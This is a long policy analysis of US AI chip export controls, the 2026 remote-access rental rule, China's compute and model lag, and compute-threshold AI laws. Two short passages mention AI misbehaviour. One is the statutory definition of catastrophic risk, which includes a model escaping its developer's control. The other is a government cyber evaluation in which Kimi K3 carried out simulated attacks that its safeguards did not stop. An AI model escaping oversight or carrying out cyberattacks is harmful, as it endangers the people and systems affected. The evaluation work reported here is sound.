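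The Commerce Department has concentrated on punishing violations. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) describes rising penalties and a slowdown in government training for exporters. Large fines may deter Nvidia or Supermicro, which have a lot to lose. They are less of a threat to a shell company that exists for only a few shipments, and BIS can stop such a company only by checking where the chips are. For this reason, Congress has considered requiring chips to report their location.

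### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on chips that it doesn't own or that are in another country. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. *Fortune* (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was looking into the matter.

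The United States had left this possibility open for years. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or code, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The position made sense when the main concern was a foreign buyer taking a machine apart or putting it in a weapon, but AI controls are supposed to deny access to the computation itself.

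The amount of compute on the rental market is far larger than any estimate of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 analysis, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. Chinese companies used only part of that, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include the part they used. The House of Representatives passed a bill, sponsored by the Republican Michael Lawler, to extend export controls to remote access, but the administration acted before the Senate did.

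### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will rent a lot of computing power to certain customers, rather than declaring the rental itself an export. Throughout, it uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

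These customers are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve them above the limit. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller can't avoid the duty by choosing not to ask. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

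The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 across the chips those customers can use. It applies to a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A cloud company could therefore exceed the limit across several sites even if no single site does.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres already above the limit when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts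 commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is a separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, and applies whether or not the chips will be rented out. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The exempt sales to American companies require monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose standing in the export control system.

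### What the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit corresponds to about 758 of them (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), or roughly 330 of the newer B200s. Each H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Training runs typically achieve well under the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

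758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The largest permitted rental would provide less than half of one per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. At that limit, a developer would need more than fifty years to match Grok 4's training compute on the same chips, so the rule should prevent anyone from training a frontier model from scratch within one permitted rental.

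A developer can do useful work with 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer could train a model with 10 billion weights on nearly 40 trillion tokens, enough for a capable small model. That is also roughly two-thirds of the compute that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, which competed with leading models of that year. Better algorithms have since reduced the compute needed for that level of ability. A developer could also use the chips to specialise an existing open-weight model, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

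Running models is easier still. If one copy of a large model needs about 32 chips, 758 H100s can run more than twenty copies at once, continuously. That wouldn't support a popular chatbot in China, but it would be plenty for a small group using a model to look for flaws in software. The rule is therefore better suited to slowing a state's race to the frontier than to stopping the spread of capabilities that existing models have.

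The limit also applies to data centres and does not cap a customer's total rentals. A company with contracts at several unlinked sites could rent more than 758 H100s, though it would have trouble using them efficiently for a single training run. Because the limit is fixed, it will quickly fall further behind the computing power used at the frontier. But as algorithms improve, the same number of chips will bring a developer closer to any particular dangerous capability.

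### Objections and doubts about enforcement

Cloud companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the most disputed points. Modern cloud services depend on moving work between sites, so an operator may have to monitor its Chinese customers across a whole region. The argument for adding up linked sites is that a limit on single buildings would be easy to evade, because a company could split its chips between two buildings on the same street.

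BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely, and the law firm Morrison Foerster also calls these claims contestable. Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to worry about them. BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of existing rules, which already required a licence to ship the same chips to the same companies. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it does not show that renting the chips was unlawful before.

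Powers (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes compliance harder. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must answer exporters' questions and bring enforcement cases, did not draft the new rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

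Enforcement will be difficult even with good guidance. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell from the count who is using them from abroad. BIS will depend on operators' records of their customers, and a customer can hide its ownership. The exemption for recommender systems makes enforcement harder because the chips that rank videos can also train language models, so an operator has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

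BIS still has some leverage. A data centre that wants to stay in business will need new chips every few years, and nearly all of them fall under US export law, so the threat of future restrictions is serious for a large operator. The threat is much weaker against an operator that plans to close after one profitable contract. Large rentals also leave contracts, payments and network records that investigators can request. Malaysia and Singapore have their own reasons to cooperate, since both want to keep their data-centre industries.

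Closing the rental market could also increase smuggling. Epoch AI notes that tightening the rules in October 2023 and April 2025 made smuggling more attractive, and a developer that loses its rented chips has the same incentive. Rented chips have an advantage for the United States over smuggled ones because the provider can cut off the customer. This is a reason to license some rentals under close supervision, which case-by-case review would permit.

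The same discretion would let officials approve large rentals for diplomatic reasons. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to Tang, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump made the remark on the day the administration issued the new rule, as he left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

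## What the limits have done to China's compute and models

Chinese developers have obtained a good deal of American computing power through smugglers and foreign data centres, but they still have far less than their American rivals. Researchers can roughly estimate the shortage and measure how many months Chinese models are behind, but it is much harder to work out how much of either gap the American limits caused.

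### How much compute each side has

Aqib Zakaria, the ChinaTalk analyst who also estimated smuggling, put China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague instead estimated how much compute the country's AI workloads need, and got 2.8 million. The close match means little, because the colleague had already seen Zakaria's figure and admits to a lot of guesswork. ChinaTalk also stresses that the supply estimate could vary widely.

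Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips and legal imports | about 1.2 million |
| – of which Nvidia H20s | about 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Rented abroad (not in the total) | unknown, between 670,000 and 9 million |

The figure of 1.2 million follows from Epoch AI's remark that documented smuggling, at nearly 300,000, equals about a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives the bounds on renting, which are far apart because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. The same analysis attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 to American cloud companies, eight times as much as China has at home. If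 Chinese companies rent 670,000 of those 16 million, the ratio falls to about six.

The gap in new chips is wider. The think tank IFP estimates that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. The ratio is 21 if Nvidia's Blackwell chips are measured at 8-bit arithmetic and 49 at 4-bit.

Licensed H200s could have narrowed that gap a lot, but they haven't, partly because of the Chinese government. According to a Reuters report republished in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 does the same arithmetic per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000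 H100-equivalents, nearly a third of all the computing power China had at home a year earlier.

### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million much faster chips in 2026. Huawei's newest design, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

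Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, came closer to Nvidia's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the H200 only about 30 per cent ahead of it. But a teardown found that the 910C contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so its performance is weak evidence of what Chinese plants can do. The 950 depends much more on SMIC. It has two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the pieces smaller to reduce waste, since a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Without EUV machines, SMIC will struggle to improve on that.

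SMIC can nevertheless produce more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that its baseline forecast for Ascend production would need 20,000 at most. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million Ascends shows how it gets by:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
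|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. That is tolerable when a model processes a prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, but the lower bandwidth slows the model down when it generates an answer.

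By the time the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies had stored more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. The control has therefore taken about two years to have its full effect, and Huawei's 2025 output reflects the stockpile more than Chinese industry's own capacity. Even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be optimistic. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume.

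Prices fit this account. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. But memory is scarce worldwide, and even Nvidia is reducing the amount in one of its chips, so the American control accounts for only part of the increase.

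Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Memory would be less of an obstacle by then, as Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold. But Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in a very optimistic case for Chinese memory production, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

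These are long-range projections from company roadmaps and industry estimates, and they measure arithmetic speed, where Huawei is weakest. Correcting for these weaknesses and for Huawei's larger systems would not close the hundredfold gap. By total memory bandwidth, Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3 per cent. Huawei also connects far more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does, 8,192 in its newest product, but it has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well the chips work together.

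### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by scoring the best Chinese model on a set of tests and finding when an American model first reached that score. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

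CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a similar method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. The method comes from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It then compared the release dates of models with similar ability.

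DeepSeek's own results were more flattering, putting V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which the model rewrites programs in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, and a test can't distinguish between models when most of them score above 90 per cent. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing any scores.

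The same disagreement arose in July 2026 over Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated its lag in several ways:

| Model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own tests | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
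| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| Moonshot's next models | Time to match Claude Mythos Preview | about 8.6 |

More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Chinese developers have concentrated. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's, which gives more credit for hard tasks. The last row extrapolates Moonshot's recent progress to estimate when the company will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. This gives a longer lag than a backward comparison, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of earlier models and a backward comparison ignores any progress the leader has made since passing the follower's present level.

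Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had closed "almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for March as 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the state newspaper China Daily was reporting about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores rise, and a small difference in score can hide a large difference in what the models can do.

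One example is cyber capabilities, which matter most for proliferation. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached between 28 and 29. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Even with a lag of a few months, a capable model still becomes available for anyone to download.

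### Turning a compute gap into a time gap

A simple formula connects the shortage of chips with the lag in models. Suppose that the leader's compute grows g-fold each year and the rival always has 1/k as much. The rival's compute today is what the leader had some time ago, when the leader's compute was also 1/k of its present level. Compute grows by a factor of g^t in t years, so g^t = k and

lag = ln(k) / ln(g).

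With k = 5 and g = 4, the lag is 1.61 / 1.39 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months. The value of 5 is slightly below the ratio of six to eight between American and Chinese compute at the end of 2025. The value of 4 is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. If developers could expand only as fast as Nvidia's projected output, which roughly doubles each year, the lag would be much longer:

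| | g = 5 | g = 4 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 12 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| k = 8 | 16 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| k = 25 | 24 months | 28 months | 56 months |

All of these are longer than the four to eight months that the better measurements show for 2026. The formula rests on three assumptions, none of them quite true: that ability depends only on compute, that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best model, and that the ratio between their compute stays constant.

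The follower can also use improvements in algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and both sides get them at once. The leader's effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year, and the lag for k = 5 falls to ln(5) / ln(12) years, or just under eight months. A follower can also catch up by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs.

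Chinese developers can also put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that these runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute but 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. With those shares, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute could train its best model with nearly half as much compute as the leader uses for its own, and the lag at g = 4 would be six and a half months. With both adjustments, the lag would be under four months.

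The formula can therefore be made to fit any of the serious measurements, so a fit doesn't confirm it. It is more useful for showing how the lag should respond to a change. Because the formula uses logarithms, raising k from 5 to 25 only doubles the lag. A control that makes a rival's position five times worse adds the same lag whether the rival started level or already had only a fifth of the compute. When the frontier grows more slowly, the same shortage produces a longer lag.

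The formula can also show how much of the total lag a control causes. China would probably have had less AI compute than the United States even without the limits, since American companies began investing earlier and more heavily. If it would have had half as much, that alone would produce a lag of six months at g = 4, and the limits would account for the other eight of the 14 months. With the threefold improvement in algorithms included, the limits would account for between four and five months. Nobody knows what the ratio would have been without the limits, so these figures show only what size of effect is plausible.

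The tests used to measure the lags also run only one copy of a model at a time. A country short of chips can have a model nearly as good as the leader's but run far fewer copies of it, which limits how many people it can serve, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many automated agents it can deploy. Moonshot came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. The shortage may therefore be holding back China's use of AI more than the benchmarks suggest.

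### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Chinese developers have blamed the chip limits. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Executives have reasons to say this, since a shortage explains why a model is behind and supports requests for state help. The more convincing evidence is that companies pay well above the normal price for smuggled chips and grey-market memory, which they wouldn't do if domestic products served them equally well.

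Critics of the controls reply that scarcity has made China stronger. In Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, an account of the company's annual conference, Huawei's Eric Xu says that export controls forced it to build its own supply chain. DW, the German broadcaster, links the American curbs to Chinese companies' preference for cheap, "good enough" open models. There is good evidence that DeepSeek's models are efficient. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. DeepSeek trained the earlier V3 on H800s, and its engineers wrote special code to work around the slow link between those chips.

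Epoch AI describes how the controls could strengthen Huawei over time. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to run more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips. That exposes faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then repair, and the repairs attract more developers. Nvidia's own software improved in much the same way. Epoch AI thinks Huawei has barely begun this process and that its software is still years behind. Efficient methods also help the side with more chips, since American developers can adopt what DeepSeek publishes and apply it to more compute. Scarcity can lead developers to find better methods sooner, but the gains would have to be very large to make up for having a sixth of the compute.

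Defenders of the controls argue that China would have pursued its own chips whatever the United States did. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. IFP expects China to sustain demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and limits on foreign chips, regardless of American policy. It also argues that imported chips would add to Chinese production without displacing it, because Huawei can't meet domestic demand. The H200s in Hong Kong are the clearest support for this view. Washington had allowed the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing held most of them back to protect its own industry.

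They are weaker evidence about what China would have done without the controls. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington ban several Nvidia chips, permit them and ban them again. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes a widespread fear that relying on the chip would make China's AI depend on a supply that Washington could cut off at will. Four years of controls may have created part of that fear. Even the Chinese policies that predate 2022 were partly a response to earlier American action, such as the restrictions on Huawei from 2019. Most plausibly, China wanted independence anyway, and the controls made that goal more urgent and gave Huawei a protected market, but also kept Huawei from buying what it needed to take advantage of that market.

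### The missing comparison

Researchers can't measure the effect of the controls properly because they can't observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy what it liked. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because the modern race in language models began only weeks later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The limits also took effect gradually, and Chinese companies found ways around them. Rhodium Group, a research firm, points out that the United States was slow to close loopholes, which left time for stockpiling, and that Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through two little-known Chinese design companies, Sophgo and PowerAir. Sources inside the US government put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips a year, while other forecasters, who counted the processors from TSMC, put it at 700,000 or more.

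The memory control is the closest thing to a clean test of whether the limits have held back China's hardware. SMIC could make more processors than Huawei can equip with memory, and Chinese companies could buy that memory freely until December 2024. If they could still buy it, Huawei would almost certainly be making more and better AI chips in 2026. That conclusion doesn't depend on guesses about Chinese motives or American investment, although the worldwide memory shortage would still have limited Huawei somewhat.

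DeepSeek offers the most direct comparison of Chinese and Nvidia chips for training models. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia. The same team had the same goal on both kinds of chip, so the Ascend hardware and its software probably caused the delay. However, this is only one case, and Huawei's systems have improved since. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors. Cunningham examines this claim, among others, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese chips can now handle large training runs, and the remaining problem is that there are too few of them.

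The effect of the limits will soon be easier to test, because Huawei is using up its foreign memory, Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, and overseas data centres above the new rental limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, barely more than CAISI measured in April. If compute matters as much as the lag formula assumes, models trained in 2027 should be further behind than that. If Chinese developers are still only four or five months behind at the end of 2027, the missing chips will have delayed them much less than the controls' supporters hoped.

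## Laws triggered by training compute, and what they miss

Export controls limit who can obtain AI chips, while laws passed by the European Union and three American states apply to the developers of AI models. Under these laws, a developer has extra legal duties once the compute used to train a model passes a threshold, set as a number of operations. It is fairly easy to work out which models are above the threshold, but less clear that those are the dangerous ones, because developers now improve their models in ways that add little to the number of operations counted.

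### How to estimate training compute

For a language model, anyone who knows two numbers can make a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token it reads, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights count.

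The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under California's 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train the same model on more than 41 trillion tokens to exceed California's threshold.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers give two methods for estimating training compute. One uses the model's architecture, as this formula does, and the other uses how long the chips ran and how fast. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example in which 370,000 hours on H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At full rated speed, the chips would have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the example implies that they ran at about half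 that speed.

A developer close to a threshold could end up on either side of it by assuming a slightly different share. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute has no standard measure. They consider the details unimportant because training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so a developer just below a threshold would soon pass it.

### Four laws and two thresholds

The EU AI Act has two tiers. The European Commission considers a model "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its developer must provide documentation and comply with copyright law. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, which includes risks to safety and loss of control over the model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or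 expecting to pass it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

The American laws are close copies of one another. California's came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definitions almost word for word, and Illinois adopted them too, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. In all three states, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

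| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model | As in California, and file a disclosure statement | As in New York, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
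| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Dates | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |

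### Disclosure with few prohibitions

The state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

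A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for these dangers, what safeguards it applies and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The developer decides what level of danger is too high. It must follow the framework, but can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

None of the three states forbids a company to train or release a model that fails its tests. All three prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois also prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating without a filed disclosure statement, but this requirement is weaker than a licence. The statement lists only the company's names,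 addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The EU act is stricter, since developers have to reduce the risks as well as describe them. In serious cases the EU's AI Office can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The act's fines also grow with the size of the company. The maximum for a developer with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, while New York would fine the same company at most $1 million for a first violation. But a report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

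These laws do little directly to stop proliferation. A company publishing a model's weights in California has to publish a report by the day of release, but it doesn't need permission or have to wait. All three states require developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a company's best model without the company having to tell the state.

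These laws may do more to slow racing between companies. If a company drops a safety test because a competitor is about to release, it either breaks its own framework or has to publish a reason for changing it. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public does.

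Supporters think disclosure is about as much as legislators can sensibly require for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

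The revenue test also creates a large exemption. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about a new frontier model and report critical incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train the world's most capable model without counting as a large developer.

### How many models are above the lines

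Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found about 20 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of December 2024, and none known to exceed 10²⁶. By April 2025, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ and two were above 10²⁶, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Both counts come from Epoch AI's data and cover only models whose compute outsiders could estimate. They are also out of date, since they predate Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and passed both thresholds with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

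Kumar and Manning expect the totals to rise steeply by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

To get these figures, they first projected total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total.

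Under that pattern, each tenfold range of size contains roughly the same number of models. When the largest training run grows tenfold, it adds a new range above a fixed threshold, and earlier models above the threshold still count. The total therefore keeps growing even if developers release no more models each year than before.

The forecast counts models, not legal cases. Neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to a model that a Chinese company trains and releases only in China, and some image and video models may not count as general-purpose in the EU. But some companies that modify existing models will have their own duties. The number of companies involved will grow more slowly than the number of models, and the revenue test limits it further in the American states.

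Kumar and Manning worry that regulators will hire enough staff for 30 models and then have to supervise 165. Many of those models will be ordinary by 2028. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.1-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, 700 times the American threshold.

### Compute after pretraining

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to an article Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act.

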